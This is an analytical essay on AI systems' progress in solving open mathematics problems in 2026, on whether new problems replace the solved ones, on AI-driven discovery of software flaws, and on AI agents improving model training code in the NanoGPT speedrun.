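| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A published result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues report OpenAI's own split between full solutions and special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the rates much.

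OpenAI says a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This claim leaves out any prompts that failed.

Applying Leech and colleagues' figure of $100 to $1,000 per result to all 4,000 problems gives a rough total of $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. The true figure may be higher, because failures often cost more than successes, as they did when Astra worked on Bloom's problems. If the total was $4 million, OpenAI got results on 372 problems for a sum comparable to what it had spent on Navier–Stokes.

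### Why 45%, 2% and 9% don't form a trend

Leech and colleagues point out that October's rate is lower than the 45% OpenAI achieved in an "earlier announcement", but they don't describe the pool of problems used for that earlier figure. The 45% is hard to reconcile with the August batch, because ten solutions at that rate would mean a pool of about 22 problems, far fewer than the rumoured 500.

We can't learn anything about the model from the fall from 45% to 9% without knowing which problems were in the pool. In the earlier example of 100 problems, a solver that tries only the 20 easy ones solves half of them in one round. If the same solver tries all 100, its rate drops to 11.6%, only because the list now includes the harder problems. A company that tests its model first on a small set of promising problems and then on thousands of others should expect a drop of about this size.

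The rise from 2% in August to 9% in October is also hard to interpret. The model had probably improved, but the pool was also about eight times larger, and special cases counted as results. We don't know how much the two lists overlapped. If OpenAI chose its first 500 problems for their importance and then added thousands of narrower ones, the rate could have risen even if the model hadn't improved.

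### Famous problems fell more often than the rest

Several famous problems were solved in October, though they should have been solved last if AI systems solve the easiest problems first and the famous problems are the hardest.

One example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release and found that it rests on a strange new code, quite unlike the ones specialists had been using. So the conjecture was hard by documented human effort, the best advance measure we have, and the solution does not look like a small change to an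 existing argument.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made a broader count. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The pace of the last six months was therefore about 70 times the average over those 34 years.

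The 32% covers every solver and any number of attempts, and nobody has added up what the failures cost, so it isn't a success rate in the sense used for the other campaigns. But it does show that AI has been solving famous problems as well as obscure ones.

#### Were they mostly false conjectures?

The low-hanging-fruit argument could still hold if the famous problems looked harder than they were because people had spent decades trying to prove something false. This explanation fits the unit distance conjecture, and in August Gowers thought it seemed to fit almost all the famous problems AI had solved.

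Few of the later results are counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of October's 372 results, or 21%, that way. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade. If anything, AI systems have relied on counterexamples slightly less than people have.

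#### 90 of the top 500

We can also use the October release to compare famous and less famous problems within one campaign. Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list by the website ProofAtlas, or 18%, compared with 9.3% of the whole pool.

The real gap is wider, because the 9.3% includes the famous problems. If OpenAI's model tried all 500 famous problems, it got results on 18% of them and on 8% of the other 3,500. If it tried only some of the 500, its rate on those it tried was higher than 18%. Luck can't explain the gap, since an equal rate for all problems would give about 47 results on the famous ones instead of 90.

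So within this pool, fame did not indicate which problems were hardest for the model. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge their importance, which includes their fame and reach across fields. Difficulty is not a criterion, which makes the result less surprising. ProofAtlas also says the ranking is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next.

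There are also several ways in which selection could produce the gap, even if famous problems are harder.

Partial credit is probably the most important. A big question has many special cases, each of which gives the model another chance at a publishable result. ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 problems as open with some subcases solved. TechSpot notes that the October release contained advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems but didn't fully solve any of them. If the 90 include special cases, the famous problems' rate of full solutions could be much closer to the average. But for that rate to be no higher than the average of 5.9%, at most about 30 of the 90 could be full solutions, whereas nearly two-thirds of the results in the whole release were.

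Some famous questions can also be fully solved by a tiny improvement. For decades nobody knew a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. OpenAI's model found one that takes roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. It also found a similar improvement for the Fourier transform, a basic tool in signal processing. Even for numbers with 10¹⁰⁰ digits, the formula saves less than one part in a trillion of the steps. The result matters because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, which any improvement would have done.

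OpenAI may also have put more effort into some problems than others. It says that its most famous result in the release, on the zeros of the zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more computing than average. If OpenAI also used more computing on other famous problems, that would raise their success rate.

Finally, the way problems were selected could create a misleading pattern. If a problem got into the 4,000 either because it was famous or because specialists knew it was hard, the less famous problems in the pool would be unusually hard. Famous problems would then seem easier by comparison, even if they are no easier than others in mathematics as a whole.

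Apart from any selection effect, famous problems may also be falling because they have a large literature of partial results and methods that partly worked, all of which a language model can draw on. Yuen noted that Astra's proof of the quantum games result starts where his 2016 paper stopped. An obscure problem may be easier for a specialist who spends a month on it, but harder for a model because there is little earlier work to build on.

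I think partial credit and extra effort explain a good part of the gap between 18% and 8%. But their effects would have to be very large to reverse it, and they can't explain why problems like the Unique Games Conjecture were solved at all.

### Results that rest on other results

The selection effect assumes that solving one problem leaves the others unchanged. In October there was direct evidence that it doesn't.

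Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question for fractions stayed open until OpenAI's model answered it in a 62-page paper. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof depends on two other new number theory results in the same release. They also found that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

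If the model proved the two number theory results because it needed them for Hilbert's problem, they were steps in one solution, and counting them separately inflates the total. This counts as unlocking only if somebody would have wanted those results anyway. A paper can also cite a result without needing it.

Five papers out of 722 is also a small share, but the way OpenAI ran the campaign left little room for one result to unlock another. If each agent got one prompt about one problem, most agents had no chance to use what the others had found. The number of dependent results in such a release is therefore more like a minimum.

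Some of the solutions used older human ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over time. He and Sabine Braun had recently used it in a paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Neither problem had come to seem easier to the people working on it, but the solver only had to know about the trick and think of trying it.

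People will be slower to build on the October results. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet. He expected mathematicians to find all sorts of uses for the ideas once they did. If he is right, much of the progress that these results make possible is still to come, unless AI systems use the ideas first.

### From a zero-free strip to the Riemann hypothesis

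The most important case of possible unlocking took about six weeks.

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that their real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the edges of the strip, and these slivers get narrower further up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is empty.

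The zeros control how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard prediction. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error to about x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹², so the full hypothesis would give a limit a billion times sharper than the October result, even though that result was a huge advance on what came before.

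Experts had not seen the strip as a natural halfway point. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge dates the first step towards the proof of the full hypothesis to 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. The release included an argument about Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros that would make the primes behave irregularly. A stronger result had already superseded the argument, but Alpöge saw that it used a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had applied to a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. One part of Stepanov's method was missing. Alpöge and Claude spent the following weeks finding a substitute, and they had a proof by mid-November.

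This is good evidence of unlocking, because one lab's published argument gave a specialist at another lab an idea, and the specialist names that argument in describing the work. It doesn't prove that the hypothesis would otherwise have stayed open. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days and had worked with Claude on related mathematics for months. The solver also differed from OpenAI's in almost every respect, with a different model, expert guidance and many rounds of work instead of one prompt. We can't say how much of the progress between October and November came from the new idea and how much from the new solver.

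The proof covers the zeta function and the related functions in OpenAI's October theorem, so it also made that theorem's zero-free strip obsolete. A list of solutions can include both results, but mathematicians needed only the proof. If the proof had come first, the strip would never have counted as a solved problem.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes that the argument seems, on a first look, to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao says this proof follows one of the routes experts had expected, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that a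 true solution lies close to it. For that problem, people had a plan but lacked the means to carry it out. More computing can overcome that kind of difficulty more readily than it can make up for a missing idea.

The first proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was much longer than it needed to be. Five days after Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the short version proves exactly the same five theorems and passed checks by six separate programs.

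### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, three days after the Riemann hypothesis was settled, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month. This famous conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

The question compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all.

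The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table, but the minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in about n³ steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of steps needed for the permanent can't be bounded by any fixed power of n, however large.

One of OpenAI's ten August results addressed the same question, showing that any formula for the permanent needs at least about n⁴/log n operations. That leaves open whether n⁵ or n¹⁰⁰ operations would be enough. The November proofs rule out every power of n, and they apply to circuits, which are harder to bound than formulas because they can reuse intermediate results.

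After the August result, the conjecture still looked far from proved. Raising a bound from one fixed power to a slightly higher one never yields a proof for all powers, so nobody could have predicted the November proofs by extrapolating from that result. I know of no evidence that the August argument led to the later proofs. However, two labs released proofs on the same day, which suggests that by then more than one solver was able to prove the conjecture.

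### The early-2026 view as a forecast

Early in 2026, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours.

Both statements were fair descriptions of the early results, but "nowhere near" soon failed as a forecast. If it meant that AI would not solve a major problem in 2026, the unit distance result refuted it in May, and many more results did so from August to November. A weaker forecast, that AI's successes would stay concentrated among obscure problems, was wrong by October, when OpenAI's model was getting results on famous problems at about twice its rate on the others.

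Litt's own forecast was more accurate. He expected that AI might settle some mildly interesting conjectures within a year, which was right about the direction of the change but far too cautious about its size.

A more defensible claim is that most open problems were still beyond the solvers of the time. That remained true in October, when about 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had no published result. But this is weak evidence about what comes next. In the October release, OpenAI's model had proved only a zero-free strip, a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, and the full hypothesis was settled six weeks later.

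## Whether new problems replace the solved ones

OpenAI's October run covered a fixed list of about 4,000 problems, but people keep posing new problems in mathematics. In September 2026 Tao argued that equally good new problems don't arrive as fast as old ones are solved. If they did, a falling success rate on the old problems would matter little.

### A shortage in an infinite supply

On 8 September, Tao (2026) argued that open problems worth solving could run out even though anyone can invent new ones, just as a country surrounded by ocean can be critically short of drinking water. Nobody knows the 10^10^10th digit of pi, for example, but working it out would probably teach mathematicians nothing else.

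According to Tao, a fruitful problem shows some promise of revealing new insights or links to other questions. It also has the right difficulty, because people learn nothing from a problem that is too easy or hopeless with known techniques.

The number ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … of one over each cube, illustrates what Tao means by promise. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that no fraction equals it. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, writes that this proof has inspired him for over 30 years, because it hints at an unexplained link between arithmetic and a certain class of functions rather than because of its conclusion. A computer certificate of the same result, with no ideas anyone could follow, would have been worth far less to him.

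The right difficulty for a problem depends on the solver, so a problem can become too easy as solvers improve, even if no one has worked on it. Tao says AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, which makes it hard to find promising new problems there. He says there is no clear new frontier between what AI can and can't solve, because the models change so quickly and AI companies refuse to publish their failures.

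People who spend years on a problem usually find other problems along the way. An AI system used only to get the answer doesn't need to find any, and Tao lists "new targets located" among the things mathematicians lose when AI solves problems this way.

Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, fears that mathematicians will stop sharing their best questions, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He reports that colleagues have told him they will no longer post their papers online before publication, and he now advises his own students to be more careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one mathematician's anecdotes, but if this caution spreads, the public supply of problems could shrink even if mathematicians think of as many as ever.

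### How many new problems does a solution raise?

Suppose mathematicians have 2,000 good open problems and solve 5% of them, or 100, each year. Suppose also that each solution raises 0.9 new good problems on average, and that another 10 a year come from outside mathematics, for example from physics or biology. Then 100 new problems arrive each year, and the total stays at 2,000.

Now suppose AI increases the share of problems solved each year to 50%. The table shows how many problems get solved if AI solutions lead to as many new problems as human ones did, and if they lead to fewer.

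| Year | Solved, with 0.9 new problems per solution | Solved, with 0.5 new problems per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 955 | 755 |
| 5 | 833 | 330 |
| 10 | 667 | 94 |
| Long run | 100 | 20 |

If each solution raises k new problems and k is less than 1, the long-run number solved is 10/(1 − k) a year. If k is 1 or more, the stock never runs out. The formula doesn't include the solver's strength, so a stronger solver gets through the backlog sooner but doesn't change the long-run number. In these terms, Tao worries that AI lowers k. The drop in k would be easy to miss at first, because even in the worse case mathematicians would solve more than the old 100 problems a year for nine years.

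Nobody has measured k. The Erdős site keeps gaining entries, but they are Erdős's old questions, so they can't be used to measure the supply of new ones. Lists of famous problems aren't much help either, because a new problem is usually added only after years of discussion. These lists would therefore shrink for a while even if the supply of good problems were steady.

#### The case that solutions open new ground

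Calegari thinks that central problems only mark the natural boundaries of what mathematicians understand, and that solving them is the first step towards new questions. He says the October release made very little progress on the Langlands program, and that even a complete solution would not finish number theory.

His historical example supports both answers, as he admits. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The announcement was premature, and the last case took two more decades. Rich questions remained, such as why the exceptional group called the Monster exists. But with the famous problem solved, most mathematicians turned to other subjects. So a solution can leave good questions behind and still reduce the number of people working on them.

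Percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through random networks, may now face the same risk. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, as saying after the October release that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been "claimed to be proved".

Whether new problems replace the solved ones depends largely on whether people can understand the new proofs. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Until recently nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it, but AI makes that possible. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know next. In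 *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) published, twenty-five Fields medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

The first step in Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis came from one of OpenAI's badly written October papers. This is the best evidence so far that a hard-to-read proof can still lead to further work, though one specialist's success may not be typical.

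In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) replies that mathematicians choose their own problems, so they can move on to harder ones. He thought plenty would be left, because AI had so far solved problems by "cobbling together available techniques". He published this the day before the October release, whose proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't seem to fit that description. But his advice to move on to harder problems doesn't depend on the description.

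New questions can also come from outside mathematics. Auffinger says that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics. He recalls that attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift helped motivate a new class of random processes. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public list of open problems in applied mathematics, each with its motivation and references, partly to help students learn to ask good questions.

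There is no sign yet that mathematics is running out of open problems. In August, Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that about 99% of current questions would be solved by the end of 2026. Two months later, most of the problems in OpenAI's run still had no published result. In *Math 2.0*, an October talk, Tao (2026) said that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing, and that there is no limit to how hard problems can get. "Mathematics is infinite," he told an audience at Harvard in November, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. This is consistent with his September warning, which was about finding the good problems.

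### Problems posed by AI

AI systems could also propose new problems to replace the ones they solve. *PatternMiner* (2026) gives "conjecture scarcity" as a reason to try this, and describes a language model agent that trains a small model on a narrow mathematical task, then examines how the small model gets its answers. If the small model relies on some regularity, the agent turns it into a conjecture and uses mathematical software to search for counterexamples. The agent can attempt a proof at any point.

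The approach grew out of work by Davies and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. Mathematicians studied which inputs mattered most, which led them to a new theorem. This human interpretation was the slow part, and in PatternMiner the agent does it instead.

AI systems can already produce conjectures in bulk. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) cites LeanConjecturer, which writes conjectures in Lean and screens out malformed and trivial ones. But the same paper notes that earlier systems did not aim directly at problems mathematicians would find tasteful. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) adds that judging whether a generated conjecture is new and significant often still takes a person, so generating more conjectures does not by itself supply more problems worth solving.

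Difficulty is much easier to test for than promise, since a system can try to prove its own conjecture and discard it if it finds a proof immediately. Avigad's example of promise is the lecture in which Bernhard Riemann introduced the general idea of a curved space of any dimension. The lecture was published in 1868, and Einstein built general relativity on that idea decades later. Avigad argues that no training method that rewards a model for good results could have judged Riemann's choices, because their benefits were too diffuse and too far off.

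I don't think this settles the matter. Riemann's colleagues couldn't wait fifty years either, and they judged the lecture by taste. A model might learn some of that taste from the record of which past problems led to later work, and *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) already tries to guide agents by encoding how theorems build on one another. But these four papers date from the second half of 2026 or just before it, so nobody can yet know whether mathematicians will find the conjectures fruitful.

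### Flaws in software

Programmers refill the pool of software flaws every time they write new code. AI has also transformed the search for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the flaws disclosed in 2025 with those disclosed in part of 2026, in *How much has discovery accelerated?*. Its list includes cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, a library for encrypting it:

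| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Most of the extra bugs must have been older ones that earlier searchers had missed, because the jump was sudden and cURL's developers did not start writing code eight times as fast. Many may have been found with AI but not labelled that way, and people may also have been looking harder.

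The totals kept climbing in the autumn, so they don't yet show the backlog running out. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with an average of about 260 a month up to early August. By mid-November the year's count for all software had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

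#### Sparse or dense

Security researchers have long disagreed about how many software flaws remain. In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether they are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left, and a determined search could eliminate nearly all of them. If they are plentiful, one more fix makes almost no difference. Later that year Dan Geer argued that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

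Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the number of flaws were very large. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and found that the rate declined slowly. Half of the flaws in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years. About 38% of the flaws reported during the study came from code added later, so programmers were replacing a good part of the flaws that searchers removed.

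Even a clear decline would not prove that flaws are sparse. If some flaws are easier to find than others, the selection effect produces a decline no matter how many hard ones remain.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how many more machines it can take to find new software flaws. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records any failures. Using data from almost 300 open-source programs, they found that twice as many machines find the same known flaws in half the time. But each additional new flaw found within the same time might require doubling the number of machines again, so finding ten more would take about a thousand times as many.

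As with repeated attempts at open problems, n tests mainly reveal flaws that each have more than a 1/n chance of appearing in a single test. If about one flaw has a chance between 1/1,000 and 1/2,000, another between 1/2,000 and 1/4,000, and so on, then each doubling of n reveals about one more flaw. Finding ten more would take about 1,000 times as many tests.

A language model that reads the code has different chances of finding each flaw than a fuzzer does, so it may easily find some that a fuzzer would almost always miss. Whether flaws are sparse therefore depends partly on the method used to find them. The counts for 2026 suggest that AI could still find many flaws in places where older methods could by then find few.

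### Number, difficulty and value

As the stock of unsolved problems runs down, discoveries may become fewer, harder or less valuable, and these can change separately. In software, the number of flaws found has risen sharply. For a given fuzzer, each new flaw is harder to find than the last, but switching to AI can make flaws easier to find again. The value of the flaws found is the least certain of the three.

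The flaws found in cURL did not become more trivial overall. The share the project rated "Low" in severity fell from 7 of 9 in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026, and the number of more serious flaws rose from 2 to 14 in about half a year. The 2026 flaws marked as AI finds were less severe, with 12 of 15 rated "Low" compared with 10 of the other 21. Across its sources, METR found that the number of more severe flaws generally grew more slowly than the number of less severe ones.

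Flaws that attackers are known to have used also increased more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all disclosed flaws rose by 45%. By mid-November, however, Clubic reported that the exploited share was steady at about 1.4%. If that share held while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. Exploitation may have caught up during the autumn, or the two figures may measure different things.

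The number of exploited flaws is an imperfect measure of the value of finding flaws. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the count underrepresents recent finds. It also leaves out serious flaws that were fixed everywhere before anyone used them, even though finding them was very valuable.

Mathematics has no comparable list, and counting papers is a poor substitute. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR warns against treating this as a count of discoveries. Later work that uses a result would be a better measure of its value, but that work can take decades to appear, as it did for Riemann's lecture.

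## AI agents improving AI training code

Programmers can usually find another flaw to fix in a program or another way to make it faster. How many improvements remain matters more when the program trains an AI model, because a better training program can produce a better AI agent, which can then look for further improvements. But if agents find only the easy improvements, this cycle may soon slow.

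### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, express this worry mathematically. In their model, the possible improvements to a program are like apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower apples. A "low" apple is an improvement the agent can find, however hard it looks to people.

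Let λ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. Let xₕ and xₐ be the money spent on people (h) and on the agent (a), and let rₕ and rₐ be the rates per dollar at which each finds the remaining improvements within reach. The share of all improvements that nobody has found yet is then

λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−rₕxₕ).

The first term covers the improvements that both are looking for, and the second covers those that only people can find.

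To decide where the next dollar should go, we compare what it would find. Spent on the agent, it finds rₐ times the first term. Spent on people, it finds rₕ times the whole sum. The agent is the better buy at the start if λrₐ is greater than rₕ. Let s = e^(−rₐxₐ), which is the share of its reachable improvements that the agent itself would have left unfound. The factor e^(−rₕxₕ) cancels from both sides, so the two dollars find equally much when

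λrₐs = rₕ(λs + 1 − λ), or s = (1 − λ)rₕ / (λ(rₐ − rₕ)).

Spending should switch to people at that point. The switching point doesn't depend on how much work people have already done, because xₕ has dropped out.

Suppose the agent can find 60% of the improvements and searches five times as fast per dollar as people. Then s = 0.4/(0.6 × 4) = 1/6, so spending switches from the agent to people once the agent has found five sixths of its 60%, or half of all improvements. The remaining half is made up of the 10% of all improvements that the agent can still find and the 40% that it can't. Because the agent can find only a fifth of what is left, searching five times as fast no longer gets it more improvements per dollar than people.

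By then the agent has cost about half as much as people would have for the same progress. Doubling that spending would raise the agent's total progress only from 50% to 58%, so two runs of the agent are worth much less than two people.

### Jumps, slowdowns and self-sustaining improvement

Now suppose a new model enables the agent to find 80% of the original improvements, up from 60%. It can now find 30 of the remaining 50 points. It starts out three times as productive per dollar as people, finds another 25 points and then loses its advantage again. Progress speeds up when the new model arrives, then returns to the pace people can sustain alone.

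Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than this, partly because new AI models are released so often. They also give a version of their mathematical model in which an agent's improvements to the training code make the next agent better. Most growth models of AI research sum up progress in one number, but this one also tracks how far the agent can reach.

Suppose there are f improvements per point of difficulty just above the agent's current reach, and each one raises the next agent's reach by β points. If the agent's reach rises by a small amount d, it finds fd more improvements, which raise the next agent's reach by βfd. Improvement without human help therefore sustains itself if βf is greater than 1. If βf stays at 0.8, a gain of 10 points leads to further gains of 8, 6.4 and so on, which never total more than 40.

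The condition assumes that people haven't already found those improvements. If they have found a share h of them, the condition becomes βf(1 − h) > 1. Nobody has measured β or f, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept.

### The contest to train a small model fastest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight chips. The model must perform about as well as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 77 successive records had cut that to 1.43 minutes.

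METR (2026) sorted those records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 used an idea invented in the contest, and the rest borrowed or adapted known techniques. A third of the later records used ideas invented there. Contestants ran short of known techniques to borrow but kept inventing new ones.

The NanoGPT speedrun contest once looked finished. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Contestants may have been using AI by then without acknowledging it, so we can't be sure that they broke the record without it.

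These are some of the human and AI records:

| Record | Credited to | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to FlexAttention, a new software tool | People | 30% |
| Muon, a new method for updating the model during training | People | 21% |
| Skip connections, adapted from image processing | People | 8% |
| Paired Head Attention, a new way to link words in a text | People | 3.1% |
| Faster library calls | Hiverge's agent and a person | 1.2% |
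| Two chip operations merged into one | Intology's agent and a person | 0.9% |
| June 2026 record | Recursive's AI system | about 3% |

The June record cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to besthub.dev's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, or to 77.34, according to Wang (2026).

The AI records are of ordinary size for their period. Records 19 to 82 cut the training time by 57% in total, an average of about 1.3% each. Muon's improvement was far larger, but the comparison is unfair because Muon came when training still took half an hour. METR judged the first four AI records to be fairly shallow, but no more so than randomly chosen human records from the same months. One of the four agents noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

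#### What the improvements cost

In July, METR (2026) estimated the labour cost of the improvements people had made. Before record 19, when most ideas were borrowed, each 1% cut in training time cost about $200. After that, it cost about $2,500, and this figure did not visibly rise as training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. That fits poorly with the low-hanging-fruit argument, which predicts a steady rise. Two leading contributors told METR that ideas had become harder to find, but that their own tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

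The $2,500 figure is rough. It is based partly on a language model's estimates of how long each change took, and it leaves out time spent on background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

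With small budgets, the four newer models did better than people. People catch up at a larger budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. It ranged from $600 to $3,300 for these models, but it depends heavily on the estimate of how much people need to spend for each 1% improvement. For Opus 4.8, the horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The horizon also overstates how much is worth spending on an agent before switching to people. In the worked example, it is about 2.5 times the spending at which switching becomes worthwhile.

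The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely by trying different combinations of a few settings.

These results fit an agent with limited reach, but the limit doesn't look sharp. The newer models' gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly the same amount. The apple-picking model predicts a plateau instead, because it gives every reachable improvement the same chance of being found per dollar. If those chances vary widely, as solve probabilities do for mathematics problems, returns fall off much more gradually.

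#### Better models on the same task

Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change little besides the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model after each step. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported about 10,000 training runs by agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The best needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods, but they relied on new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not beat the baseline.

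For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed:

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
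| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Anyone who had judged AI agents by GPT-5.5 would have badly underestimated Fable 5. Luck could account for some of the smaller gaps between models, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the total gap. The software around the model seems to matter less. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared software set-ups for three models and found little effect on their final records beyond the noise.

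The gap contains only improvements that people had already found, and all the successful ingredients resembled published methods. Fable 5's 82% therefore doesn't mean that it can find 82% of all possible improvements.

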